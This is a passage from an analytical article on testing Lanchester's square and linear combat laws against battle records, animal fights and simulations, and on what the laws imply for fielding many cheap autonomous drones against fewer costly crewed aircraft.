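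Other laws also produce curves of about the right shape. Liang and colleagues cite a 2022 re-examination by Stymfal that fitted all three laws to the battle. They report R², the share of the variation in the data that a fit accounts for, as 0.99 for the square law, 0.94 for the logarithmic law and 0.90 for the linear law. The square law fits best, but the test is not demanding, since three incompatible laws all scored at least 0.90.

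Major Ronald Johnson's monograph for the US Army's staff college, *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (1989), collected the objections to Engel's method. Engel estimated the two rates of effectiveness from the same figures he used to test the law. He also judged the fit by laying one curve over the other, which is not the usual statistical method. Robert Samz, who made some of these criticisms in 1970, studied Iwo Jima two years later using different records, and Liang and colleagues count his result as further support for the law. The square law can therefore describe Iwo Jima, but the battle gives little reason to prefer that law to the others.

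### The Ardennes, Kursk and Inchon

Daily records from both sides became available in two databases, one on the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, completed in 1989, and one on the Battle of Kursk in 1943, completed in 1996. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) describes the long series of tests that followed.

Bracken started with the first ten days in the Ardennes. He gave tanks, armoured carriers, artillery and soldiers different weights and added them up to get a single strength for each side. He then searched for the effectiveness values and exponents that best fit the actual losses, with an allowance for whichever side was attacking. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) reports that the linear law fit best in all four of Bracken's models. Each Allied unit was more effective than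 a German one when he counted only combat troops, but the two were equal when he included support troops.

The result changed when Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign instead of ten days, added air sorties and estimated the exponents by linear regression, which calculates the best-fitting line directly. Neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Fricker's results were closer to the logarithmic law, since a side's losses hardly depended on how many enemies it faced, and the numbers exponent was about 0 instead of the earlier estimate of about 1.

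Clemens, whose work Yigit also summarises, applied two estimation methods to Kursk and found that the logarithmic law fitted better than the linear and square laws, though it was not the best possible fit. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tested how well a wide range of exponents fitted instead of looking only for the best one. They found that very different combinations fitted about equally well. For the Ardennes, these combinations accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in losses.

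One likely reason for these poor fits is that much of each army was not fighting on a given day. *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk* (Lucas and Dinges, 2004) therefore counts only the units in action. This improved the fit, but the linear law fitted best, with an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law.

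| Analysis | Data | Best of the three laws |
|---|---|---|
| Bracken | Ardennes, first ten days | Linear |
| Fricker | Ardennes, whole campaign with air sorties | Close to logarithmic |
| Clemens | Kursk | Logarithmic |
| Lucas and Turkes | Ardennes and Kursk | Little difference |
| Lucas and Dinges | Kursk, units in action only | Linear |

The disagreement is less surprising given how little the force ratio changes in a few days when two large armies each lose a few per cent of their men and receive replacements. There is then hardly any slope to measure, so the estimate depends on whatever else changed from day to day, such as the weather or which side was attacking. Bracken's exponent applies to a weighted score rather than a number of units, so a different weight for tanks can change it. Researchers must also choose which weapons to include. Das (2019), in *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester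 Models on the Kursk Campaign*, fitted tank losses at Kursk once with enemy tanks as the only cause and once with enemy tanks and artillery together.

Dean Hartley and Robert Helmbold got similar results for the American campaign from Inchon to Seoul in 1950. A square law with constant effectiveness did not fit. It fit better when they divided the campaign into three battles of six or seven days, each with its own effectiveness. But a model in which each side's daily losses stayed constant within a battle fit just as well. According to Yigit, they concluded that the square law was unproven but could not be ruled out.

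### Hundreds of battles at once

Comparing many battles gives a much wider range of odds. D. Willard did this in 1962 for land battles between 1618 and 1905, in a study that The Dupuy Institute describes in its reprint of a 1977 article by the physicist Janice Fain. Willard plotted exchange ratios against force ratios on logarithmic scales, as in the formula at the start of this section, and expected a slope between 0 and 1. Instead he got slopes between −0.27 and −0.87, depending on how he grouped the battles, and most were around −0.5. (Fain's article assigns 0 to the square law and 1 to the linear law, but the loss rates imply the reverse.)

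A slope of −0.5 means a numbers exponent of 0.5. So in Willard's battles, the larger army tended to lose more men than the smaller one, and the gap grew as the armies became more unequal in size. He found this disconcerting, because it would mean that soldiers become more deadly as their own side suffers casualties. He concluded that his results did not justify using Lanchester's equations for large battles.

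Fain suspected that shorter fights would agree better with the theory, since more of the troops would be in action for more of the time. She took 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, most of which lasted two or three days. The slope was −0.59, almost the same as Willard's. A more exact version of the formula gave −0.41. The force ratio accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in exchange ratios. Fain then replaced the numbers of men with scores for "combat potential" that also took account of terrain, weather, defences and sometimes morale, so she was no longer testing a law about numbers alone. The slope rose to 0.47, but the scores still accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation.

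Hartley's estimate from several hundred battles falls in the same range. In the general formula, he found a power of 0.45 for the enemy's numbers and 0.75 for a side's own, which gives an exponent of 1 + 0.45 − 0.75 = 0.7. Doubling the enemy's numbers therefore raises a side's losses by 37 per cent, while doubling its own raises them by 68 per cent. MacKay points out that, on this result, an army's own size can affect its losses at least as strongly as the enemy's size does.

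These studies are not fully independent, because their data came largely from the historian Trevor Dupuy and his companies. Helmbold and Hartley each used about 600 battles that the companies had compiled, and Fain used 60 engagements from one of the same companies. The 660 battles in Yigit's thesis also come largely from Dupuy's research. Yigit calls the quality of that data good, but the Dupuy Institute says that the government introduced errors when it computerised the original.

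Larger armies can still tend to win when the exponent is below 1. Yigit found that an attacker's chance of victory rose with the force ratio, though the ratio did not reliably predict the outcome of any single battle. Larger forces also lost a smaller percentage of their men per day, so a large army can lose more men than its enemy and still have more left.

Weiss's *Combat Models and Historical Data* (1966) analysed the American Civil War and found some support for simple equations as well as problems with them. According to Johnson, the side with more men tended to have the better exchange ratio in small battles, as the square law predicts, but the worse one in battles with more than 15,000 men on each side. Weiss suggested that as an army grows, it becomes an easier target while the fire it can produce levels off.

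Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, counted only the men effectively engaged in the same war and found that the ratio of the two sides' losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of the numbers engaged. Kirkpatrick presents this as a limit on the square law, since getting units into action matters more than having them. But the square law predicts this same ratio when it is applied to the men in action instead of the whole army. Suppose 20,000 men face 10,000 equally good men, but the ground has room for only 10,000 on each side to fight. The two sides then lose men at the same rate. Comparing the losses with the full strengths would show no advantage from numbers, even though the men fighting follow the equations for aimed fire.

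It is hard to decide which troops were effectively engaged. If a historian judges this partly from a regiment's casualties, the losses help determine the troop numbers that are supposed to explain them. The finding is much stronger where orders and positions show who was engaged.

### Air combat

Lanchester expected the square law to fit aircraft well. Records of air campaigns also give each day's sorties (flights by single aircraft) and losses.

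Ian Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted equations to the daily figures from 14 August to 30 October 1940. In the best fit, British losses were proportional to the number of German sorties to the power 1.2, and German losses to the same number to the power 0.9. Doubling the number of German sorties therefore multiplied British losses by 2.3 and German losses by 1.9. Neither side's losses depended on the number of British sorties in this fit.

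The rule that gives each side its own numbers exponent yields 1.3 for the Germans (1 + 1.2 − 0.9) and 1 for the British (1 + 0 − 0). Extra British aircraft still helped, because the same losses took longer to wear down a larger force, but they did not improve the exchange ratio. The attackers gained something from numbers, and days with more sorties favoured the Luftwaffe on average. The ratio of the two sides' losses did not depend significantly on the ratio of their sorties, whereas under the square law it would have.

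Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in the RAF's journal *Air Power Review*, extended the comparison to the Pacific, Korea and Vietnam. They again found no square law, but they consistently found a difference between attack and defence that nobody had noticed before. They argue that air power theorists have missed this difference because they combine a preference for the offensive with a general rule in favour of concentration.

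The finding bears on a dispute of 1940. Air Vice-Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory wanted to assemble several squadrons into a "Big Wing" before meeting the enemy, while Keith Park, who commanded the fighters in south-east England, usually sent squadrons up singly or in pairs. Sending squadrons up separately greatly weakens the defence under the square law but not with an exponent of 1, and it saves the time that the Big Wing needed to form up.

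Daily sortie counts are only an indirect guide to this question, however, because they combine flights at different hours and places, including many that met no enemy. If the Germans flew twice as many raids of the same size, there would be twice as many fights, and both sides' losses would roughly double whatever law held within each fight. British patrols on a quiet day would add sorties without adding fights. This could explain why German sorties predict both sides' losses so much better than British sorties do. The Battle of Britain figures are therefore strong evidence against a square law for whole air forces on a given day, but weaker evidence against one for a fight between a dozen fighters on each side. Losses per sortie also fell sharply after 15 September, and the equations fitted the later period less well.

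### Whether the square law can still fail a test

Defenders of the square law can answer that these records do not show the kind of fight it describes. Willard himself pointed out that a large battle consists of many small fights under different laws. The square law still shows in the totals if both sides divide their men among the fights in the same proportion, but not if the larger side holds its extra men back as replacements. Suppose 200 men meet 100 in ten separate fights. If the larger side sends ten men to each fight and uses the other hundred to replace those who fall, the exchange ratio stays at one to one and the battle as a whole obeys the linear law.

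Commanders also choose when to fight, which is a more serious problem for comparisons between battles. Suppose that the square law holds exactly, but that attackers bring odds of k to one only where the ground makes each defender k² times as effective as an attacker. The formula for the exchange ratio then gives a loss of k²/k = k attackers for every defender, so attackers with odds of three to one lose three men for one. A plot of these battles has a slope of −1, and an analyst would conclude that the logarithmic law holds. If the ground gives the defenders an advantage of only k to the power 1.5, the slope is −0.5, the typical value in Willard's study.

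The square law is therefore compatible with a negative slope across battles, and with almost any other slope. The same objection applies to Osipov's more favourable result, which could have arisen because larger armies tended to be better equipped or to hold better ground. A comparison across battles can establish the exponent only if it also measures quality and terrain independently of the losses.

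But if the defenders are right, the square law should fit better as the records get closer to the actual fighting. It did in Kirkpatrick's work and in Weiss's small battles, but not in Fain's short engagements. At Kursk, the linear law fit best even when Lucas and Dinges counted only the units in action. Those units still included many thousands of men with different weapons, so the test was far from ideal, but the square law should still have done better than when all the forces were counted.

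Adding more variables can produce a better fit without making the law more credible. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) improved the fit by adding a tactical factor and a variable for when the battle shifted. Fain divided her engagements by the type of defence and chose a law for each side in each group. In attacks on fortified positions, the attackers' losses followed the square law and the defenders' losses followed the linear law, which is plausible because the defenders could see the attackers. For less elaborate defences the pattern was reversed, as if the defenders had been in the open and the attackers hidden. With so few battles in each group, chance may have produced both patterns. Fain also mentions simulations of Korean War battles that came within 1 to 13 per cent of the actual casualties, but adds in a note that the method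 forced the results to agree at the beginning and end of each battle.

To test the square law fairly, researchers would decide beforehand which units can fire at which, estimate the units' effectiveness from some of the fighting, and predict losses in the rest. The law can fail such a test, so it remains a scientific claim about units in action. It has already failed several tests as a rule about the total strength of armies. The Dupuy Institute regards the whole question as settled and says that the equations failed at both the Ardennes and Kursk. Hartley and Helmbold's more cautious verdict is better for small fights in the open, about which campaign records contain little information. The difference between these verdicts matters less for a planner who knows only how many troops each side has, because the records don't justify relying on an exponent of 2.

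The war in Ukraine has not yet resolved the dispute. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* lists it among the wars to which researchers have applied Lanchester's equations. But neither government publishes full daily figures for its own strength and losses, so anyone testing the exchange ratio there has to estimate these figures for both armies, whereas Engel had to estimate them for only one.

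## Tests with ants, chimpanzees and simulated armies

In war records, force size, troop quality and terrain tend to change together, but an experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed. Experiments can also use very uneven odds, where the two laws' predictions differ most. If 40 animals fight 10 equally good ones to the finish, the larger group loses one or two animals under the square law and ten under the linear law.

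Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge brought Lanchester's laws into biology in 1993 by applying them to ants. Ant workers are sterile and fight for their colony in large numbers, often to the death. Biologists soon used the square law to explain why army ants rely on masses of workers smaller than their prey, why leaf-cutting ants send small workers instead of large soldiers to territorial battles, and why invasive ants are smaller than their relatives. But Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), who reviewed this work in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, knew of no study that had checked whether the laws predict deaths in animal fights. The facts explained by the square law also had other possible causes, since much besides battle influences the size of an ant. Cerny and colleagues (2018) similarly objected that research on which animal species dominate others had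 tested consequences of the laws instead of the laws themselves.

### Strong and weak fighters on open and complex ground

Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) report the main experiment on the effect of terrain in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*. They tested the same prediction first with simulated armies and then with ants.

The simulated armies came from Age of Empires II, a 1999 strategy game in which players can design their own maps. The strong fighters were Teutonic Knights and the weak ones were Two-Handed Swordsmen. According to a summary in Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles*, a single knight beat small groups of swordsmen but lost to five or more, and the number needed to beat him rose as the ground became more complex. Lymbery and colleagues report in *Ant warfare* (2023) that nine knights could defeat up to 50 swordsmen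 on a featureless map, but 60 surrounded and overwhelmed them. On a map where water funnelled the swordsmen into narrow approaches, nine knights beat as many as 70.

This is the direction Lanchester's reasoning predicts, and nobody had programmed his laws into the game. The effect is fairly small, though. Suppose the square law held on the open map and 50 swordsmen were an even match for the nine knights. The knights were outnumbered 5.6 to one, so the quality ratio of a knight to a swordsman was 5.6 squared, or about 31. If the water had turned the battle into a series of duels, the nine knights should have been able to beat about 280 swordsmen. If 70 was their limit, the exponent on numbers fell only from 2 to about 1.7.

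The results on the open map don't fit the square law exactly either. Under any fixed exponent, nine knights should match nine times as many swordsmen as one knight does. One knight could beat four swordsmen but not five, so nine knights should have lost to 45, yet they beat 50. A likely reason is that swordsmen can attack a lone knight from every side, while knights who stand together cover part of one another. Some of the swordsmen probably had to wait to attack, even on open ground.

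For the second test, Lymbery and colleagues used Australian meat ants, which are about 8 mm long, and Argentine ants, an invasive species about 2 mm long. The meat ants are nearly forty times as heavy, according to ZME Science. Many pairs wouldn't fight, but when they did, the Argentine ant was always the one to attack and the meat ant always won.

In the group battles, 20 meat ants faced between 5 and 200 Argentine ants. The simple arenas were bare plastic containers, and the complex ones were the same containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. The meat ants killed all their opponents within 24 hours in every battle, even when outnumbered ten to one. More meat ants died when they faced more Argentine ants, and fewer died in the complex arenas than in the simple ones.

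In an invented example where a meat ant has a quality ratio of 200, the 200 Argentine ants would kill about six of the 20 meat ants under the square law but only one in a series of duels. The prediction reverses when there are few Argentine ants, because the meat ants can gang up on them on open ground, and the strips should make that harder. In this example, the two laws predict equal meat ant losses when the battle starts with about 40 Argentine ants. Below that number, more meat ants should die with the strips than on open ground.

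According to Professional Pest Manager's summary, meat ant deaths were always lower in the complex arenas. If that includes the smallest groups, the strips must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by keeping some of the ants apart. But five or ten small opponents would probably kill so few meat ants that chance could easily hide a difference in either direction.

Lymbery and colleagues think their results may help explain why invasive ants do so well on disturbed land. People have often cleared away the undergrowth and debris there, which leaves an open battlefield. Putting some of it back might help the larger native species. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the meat ants won on the bare floor too. But wild colonies of Argentine ants are extremely large, and a native colony that loses more workers in every fight could still eventually lose its territory.

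An earlier experiment with a single species supports the same conclusion. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, a 2013 conference paper, describes fights in open arenas or tubes between groups of red imported fire ants with equal total mass, one made up of many small workers and the other of fewer large ones. The type of arena had no significant effect on deaths among the small workers, but more of the large workers died in the open arenas than in the tubes. Because the groups had equal mass, the comparison resembles a government's choice between spending a fixed budget on many cheap units and spending it on a few expensive ones.

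### Measuring the numbers exponent

To estimate the exponent itself, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons proposed drawing workers of a fixed size from two colonies and staging fights at several different odds. If R₀ and G₀ are the numbers at the start, R and G the numbers of survivors and α the numbers exponent, then

(R₀^α − R^α) / (G₀^α − G^α) = g/r.

The quality ratio g/r should be the same in every fight, because the workers always come from the same two colonies. The right exponent is therefore the one that makes the left-hand side most nearly equal at all the odds tested. This removes the main obstacle in the studies of human battles, which was the need to know the quality ratio beforehand.

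*An empirical test of Lanchester's square law* (2005) was the first quantitative test of this kind on animals. Plowes and Adams staged battles between fire ants at different odds and counted the dead. The deaths did not follow the square law. A group's fighting strength was roughly proportional to its size (an exponent of about 1), and the exchange ratio hardly depended on the odds. For these ants, doubling the size of the group was about as effective as doubling the effectiveness of each ant.

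In battles between termites, the larger side had a bigger advantage than the linear law predicts but a smaller one than the square law predicts. *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (Clifton and colleagues, 2022) describes 27 battles between workers from six colonies in Costa Rica, with 40 termites against 10 or 25 against 25. The researchers painted the workers' abdomens to tell the colonies apart and put them together in small dishes. To find out how many would have died without fighting, they kept fifty painted and fifty unpainted workers from each colony in separate dishes for 12 hours, and at most two died.

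Video recordings showed that each termite killed more effectively when nestmates were near. The advantage therefore did not arise in the way Lanchester described, because the square law assumes that a unit fights equally well alone and in company. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons had suggested that one animal could help another by holding or distracting an opponent while the other attacks it. Soldiers or machines might therefore gain more or less from numbers than the termites did, depending on how well they can help each other.

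Differences in quality can also be so large that numbers have little visible effect. In *Toxicity and utilization of chemical weapons*, researchers put 12 ants from one of four *Monomorium* species together with 20 to 120 Argentine ants. On average, 2 per cent of the *Monomorium* ants died in the most successful species and 97 per cent in the least successful. The number of Argentine ants had no significant effect in any of the four. But there were only 24 trials per species, and extra enemies can't change the result much when nearly all or nearly none of the ants die. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the species differ greatly than that numbers matter little.

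Death counts also leave out most of what happens in a battle. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* uses equations from chemistry to describe staged battles between two species of *Lasius* ants. It treats single ants as atoms and clusters of fighting ants as molecules that form and break up. This model needs more parameters than Lanchester's equations, but it can separate how often ants gang up from how deadly those attacks are.

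### Fighters who have to touch each other

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons had expected numbers to count for less among animals than under the square law because animals fight at close quarters. A rifle doesn't stop bullets, but an ant with stronger jaws is probably better at both killing and defending itself. An ant that is twice as strong may then kill twice as fast and survive twice as long, which would make its quality ratio four.

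A larger group can also lose more of its own members because of its size. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons give the example of ten archers, who may kill just as fast when facing 40 men as when facing 100 if targets are equally easy to find. Ants, however, have to bump into their enemies first, so a larger group has more encounters and more deaths. If this reduces the exponent on numbers to 1 and strength is squared, ants outnumbered four to one need to be only twice as strong as their enemies to break even.

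The third reason is crowding. Two ants may kill an opponent much faster than one can, but a tenth attacker adds little because there is hardly any room left around the victim. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons modelled this with a death rate that levels off as the odds get longer. With k enemies for each member of a group, the group's death rate is proportional to

k / (A + k),

where A is the odds at which the enemies reach half their maximum rate of killing. If strength counts only once, the quality ratio that the smaller group needs to break even is

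k(1 + Ak) / (k + A).

The table compares this with the two laws for A = 3, a value that Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons chose as an illustration.

| Odds against the smaller group | Square law | With crowding | Linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 16 | 7.4 | 4 |
| 10 to 1 | 100 | 24 | 10 |
| 100 to 1 | 10,000 | 292 | 100 |

At short odds, the group with crowded attackers falls about midway between the linear and square laws. At very long odds, the required quality ratio approaches three times the odds, so it rises in proportion to them, as under the linear law.

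These mechanisms limit how far the ant results apply to other combatants. Fifty riflemen can shoot at one man without getting in each other's way, and shooting well doesn't protect them from bullets. An exponent of about 1 for fire ants is therefore weak evidence about the exponent for guns. The effect of terrain should carry over better, because it depends only on whether surplus fighters can reach the enemy. But the water that protected the nine knights would have done little against archers.

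### When chimpanzees join a fight

Chimpanzees fight their neighbours too rarely for anyone to collect casualty figures like those for ants. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002) therefore looks at when wild chimpanzees are willing to fight. It uses earlier experiments in Uganda, in which researchers played the call of a single unfamiliar male from a hidden loudspeaker. Parties with three or more adult males usually called back loudly and approached. Smaller parties tended to stay quiet and approached less often.

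A model based on the square law predicted this willingness. It also implied that when there are several males on each side, these chimpanzees should enter a fight only if they outnumber the other side by at least 1.5 to one. At those odds, if the two sides are equally good fighters and fight until the smaller is wiped out, the larger loses 25 per cent of its members under the square law and 67 per cent under the linear law. To keep its losses to 25 per cent under the linear law, a group would need odds of about four to one.

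Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons objected that the chimpanzee study had shown only that numbers matter. A lower exponent might predict the same behaviour equally well, but Wilson and colleagues had not tested this. By the usual formulas, each of three males who attack a lone intruder has about a 6 per cent chance of dying under the square law and a 33 per cent chance under the linear law. Under both laws the risk falls with each extra companion, so a cautious animal would be bolder in a larger party. Its decision also depends on how much it has to gain. The intruder was a loudspeaker, so no fight took place to show whether the chimpanzees had judged the risk correctly.

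Long-term observation of wild animals records the results of real fights, but usually only which side won. For *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success in a warlike mammal* (2022), Green, Thompson and Cant analysed 19 years of fights between groups of banded mongooses. The best predictors of victory were the number of males in a group and the age of its oldest male. Age may matter because old males have far more experience of fighting. If so, one experienced member can improve the whole group's chances, which doesn't fit equations that give each unit a fixed effectiveness of its own.

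Larger groups usually win in other species too, according to the review in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (2026). Vervet monkeys are one of the few exceptions. Their larger groups spread out over more ground, and the more scattered a group was, the less likely it was to win. In the paper's mathematical model, the difficulty of coordinating a scattered group can cancel the whole advantage of its size. Lanchester's argument for concentration leads to a similar result, since a group with only half its members within reach brings no more fighters to the encounter than a group half its size that stays together.

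## Many cheap autonomous weapons against a few costly ones

A fighter pilot takes years to train, which gives an air force one reason to buy a few excellent aircraft instead of many ordinary ones. Software that can fly the aircraft weakens that reason. In January 2026, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, used Lanchester's square law to explore the possible effects in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026). They assumed that both sides have advanced AI and that neither has superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything.

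The RAND team concludes that the US military should look for ways to use AI to field larger numbers, which would reverse a long-standing policy. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) describes how the United States answered the Soviet army's larger numbers in the 1970s and 1980s with fewer, more advanced weapons, and kept to that approach after the Cold War.

### Three to one against a jet fighter

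RAND compared the German Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service, with the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. The team estimated from sorties on two days in 1945 that the jet was nine times as lethal. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs cancel that advantage, since 3² is 9. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the study, the team thinks nine to one is probably about the largest advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent. If so, the square law implies that a side with slightly more than three times as many aircraft can beat any that a comparable power builds.

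In ScienceBlog's modern version, 950 simple drones fight 300 aircraft that are nine times as lethal. Under the square law, the fighting strengths are 950² = 902,500 and 9 × 300² = 810,000, so the drones win with 304 left. That margin is thin enough for chance to matter. In the random model used earlier for small fights, the drones win about 93 per cent of the time, not every time as ScienceBlog says. The square law also predicts that 401 drones beat 200 opponents that are four times as lethal (160,801 against 160,000), but with chance included they win only 52 per cent of the time.

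ScienceBlog also describes each of the 300 aircraft as able to kill nine enemies for each aircraft lost. Under the square law, aircraft with a quality ratio of nine do this only when the two sides are equal in number. When 300 of them face 950 drones, they destroy 2.8 drones per loss at the start and average 2.2 over the whole fight. If they destroyed nine drones per loss at the start of that fight, their quality ratio would be 28.5, and they would win with about 240 left.

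### What the money buys

The RAND team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. By the fixed-budget rule, the J-20 must be at least 4.7², or about 22, times as effective as the drone to be worth its price under the square law, but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law. At RAND's ceiling of nine, the J-20 is therefore the better buy under the linear law, and the drone is the better buy under the square law.

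The table shows what happens when 100 crewed aircraft with a quality ratio of nine fight the 470 drones that the same money would buy.

| Numbers exponent | Quality ratio needed at equal cost | Result with a quality ratio of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | Drones win with 362 left |
| 1.5 | 10 | Drones win with 112 left |
| 1.3 | 7.5 | Crewed aircraft win with 25 left |
| 1 | 4.7 | Crewed aircraft win with 48 left |

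The drones win if the exponent is above about 1.4. The last two exponents in the table best fit the German and British air forces in the Battle of Britain. They are an uncertain guide to a single fight, but they make it unsafe to assume an exponent of 2 when planning how many aircraft to buy.

By the same calculation, matching the 100 crewed aircraft under the square law takes 300 drones, which cost 64 per cent as much. ScienceBlog presents this as the main novelty, because in the past the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total. Under the linear law it takes 900 drones, at nearly twice the cost of the crewed force.

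The price ratio is uncertain too, because it compares an American design with a Chinese one, and wages and accounting differ between the two countries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined the growth of fighter prices in *Updating Augustine's Law*. The study says autonomous aircraft could be cheaper than crewed fighters, but it adds a warning based on an earlier low-cost drone programme. If the price of a drone rose by 57 per cent, the ratio would fall from 4.7 to 3. Even under the square law, 100 crewed aircraft with a quality ratio of nine would then be equal in strength to the drones that the same money buys.

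Other costs favour the drones. CSIS counts only the purchase price of each aircraft, and upkeep can cost far more. In 2023, US government auditors estimated that sustaining the US F-35 fleet over its lifetime would cost $1.58 trillion. A drone needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and the RAND team suggests that an air force could store drones for years and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles.

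An air force might also lose little quality by removing the pilot. The Cipher Brief's *The Global Race to Produce AI-Driven War Machines* describes a 2024 mock dogfight in which Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, rode in an F-16 flown by AI against a piloted F-16. The fight was roughly even. But both aircraft were F-16s, so the test doesn't show whether a much cheaper airframe can compete.

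### How far two days of combat can go

Two days of fighting provide few losses from which to estimate a ratio. Suppose equal numbers of jets and Mustangs met, and 27 Mustangs and three jets were lost. The loss ratio is nine, but it would have been 6.75 with one more jet lost or 13.5 with one fewer. Such errors matter less under the square law, because the number of Mustangs needed rises only with the square root of the jet's quality. The break-even odds would be 2.6 or 3.7 to one instead of three. Under the linear law, they would be 6.75 or 13.5 to one instead of nine.

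The odds in those fights also matter. Suppose instead that 50 jets met 300 Mustangs and shot down three for every two jets lost, an exchange ratio of 1.5. Under the square law, the jets' quality ratio would be 1.5 × 6 = 9, because they were outnumbered six to one. Under the linear law, it would be only 1.5. Someone who rejects the square law for air combat therefore cannot assume that the figure of nine still holds. If it came from fights in which the jets were heavily outnumbered, their quality ratio under the linear law could be well below the 4.7 that a crewed fighter needs to justify its price. The last two rows of the table favour the crewed aircraft only if its ninefold advantage would hold at equal numbers.

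The Germans also intended the jet to attack American bombers rather than fight their escorts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Coming of the German Jets* explains that the guns and armour needed to attack the bombers had made conventional German fighters sluggish and easy targets for the escorts. The Me 262 was supposed to be fast enough to get past the escorts, and it carried four 30-mm cannon for use against the bombers. A pilot who followed this plan would avoid Mustangs wherever he could, so his record against them is a poor measure of what he could have done in a fight to the finish. It also leaves out the bombers he shot down.

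Nine is also probably not the upper limit. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses a RAND analysis that gave the American F-22 a 27 to 1 advantage over Chinese fighters. A quality ratio of 27 would exceed the 22 needed at equal cost, so the crewed aircraft would win even under the square law. But History Guild argues against simply buying more F-22s, because China can improve its aircraft as well as build more. If China cut the advantage from 27 to 12, it would need 3.5 aircraft for each F-22 instead of 5.2.

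### Getting the numbers into the fight

Lanchester's equations count only units in action, so a drone on a distant runway adds nothing to a side's strength. According to CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, the US Air Force hopes to field thousands of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous aircraft that pilots in crewed fighters would command. These aircraft will need fuel, munitions, ground equipment and people to handle them. For Mitchell Institute's *Logistics While Under Attack* (2025), planners and logisticians from the Air Force and industry worked through what such aircraft would require in a Pacific war. They thought large-scale operations would be feasible if the Air Force designs the aircraft to need as little support as possible.

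Under the square law, a shortage of runways or ground crews severely weakens a drone force. Suppose that 470 drones can only take off in waves, and that 100 crewed aircraft with a quality ratio of nine meet each wave at full readiness. The drones still win with about 143 left if they attack in two equal waves, but if they attack in three, they lose and 43 crewed aircraft survive. Short range has a similar effect if it keeps drones at the more distant bases out of the battle. Crewed aircraft need bases too, and a force that depends on a few large airfields may lose more of its strength to an attack on them.

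Jamming can disable many drones at once. If it puts half of the 470 out of action before the fight, their fighting strength falls to a quarter and 62 of the crewed aircraft survive. Greater autonomy helps because a drone that can navigate and choose targets on its own depends less on a radio link. But the RAND team warns that AI systems also give hackers something new to attack. If all the drones run the same software, one flaw could affect all of them, and buying more would not reduce that risk.

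Some defences can hit many drones with a single shot. A high-power microwave weapon, for example, can damage the electronics of every drone in its beam. If each defender disables a fixed fraction of the attacking drones per minute, while the drones use aimed fire, Deitchman's ambush equations apply. The drones take the place of the hidden guerrillas, though without their cover, and only the defenders' numbers are squared. Suppose that each minute a defender disables 5 per cent of the drones and a drone destroys 0.005 of a defender. Ten defenders are then an even match for 500 drones, and twenty for 2,000. The swarm can reduce the effect by spreading out so that only a few drones are in the beam at once, but it must then be able to attack from several directions at the same time.

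### Drones and interceptors in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown that a fairly poor country can produce cheap precision weapons in huge numbers. Horowitz and Schwartz reported in late 2024 that Ukraine could make four million drones a year and was losing about 10,000 a month. The entire US military had fewer than 5,000 aircraft. Horowitz and Schwartz call this the era of "precise mass", in which cheap weapons are also accurate.

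Drones can cost far less than the equipment they hit. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an August 2026 article from the US Army War College, cites about 2,800 recorded strikes by Russia's Lancet drones through mid-2024. A Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, and the equipment hit was often worth millions. The drones used in those strikes cost at most $98 million in total, compared with the $80 million that ScienceBlog quotes for a single F-35. But this count covers only recorded strikes, so it may omit drones that missed, crashed or were jammed. The average successful strike therefore costs more than one drone. A target's price also doesn't show how much it contributed to its army's fighting strength.

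Most of these weapons also fit the square law badly because they are destroyed in their own attack. Other drones can help a one-way drone reach its target, but it attacks at most once, however long it survives. RAND's robotic fighter is reusable, so the square law is more plausible for it than for a one-way drone such as the Lancet.

For one-way weapons, Wayne Hughes's salvo equations are a better starting point. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* uses them alongside Lanchester's laws to explain what has happened in Ukraine. In their simplest form, the number of hits is the number of accurate weapons in an attack minus the number that the defenders can stop. If the defenders can stop 80 drones, an attack by 80 scores no hits, an attack by 100 scores 20, and an attack by 200 scores 120. Doubling the attack from 100 to 200 therefore produces six times as many hits. This is a larger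 increase than the square law would give, but only because 100 drones is not far above the number that the defenders can stop.

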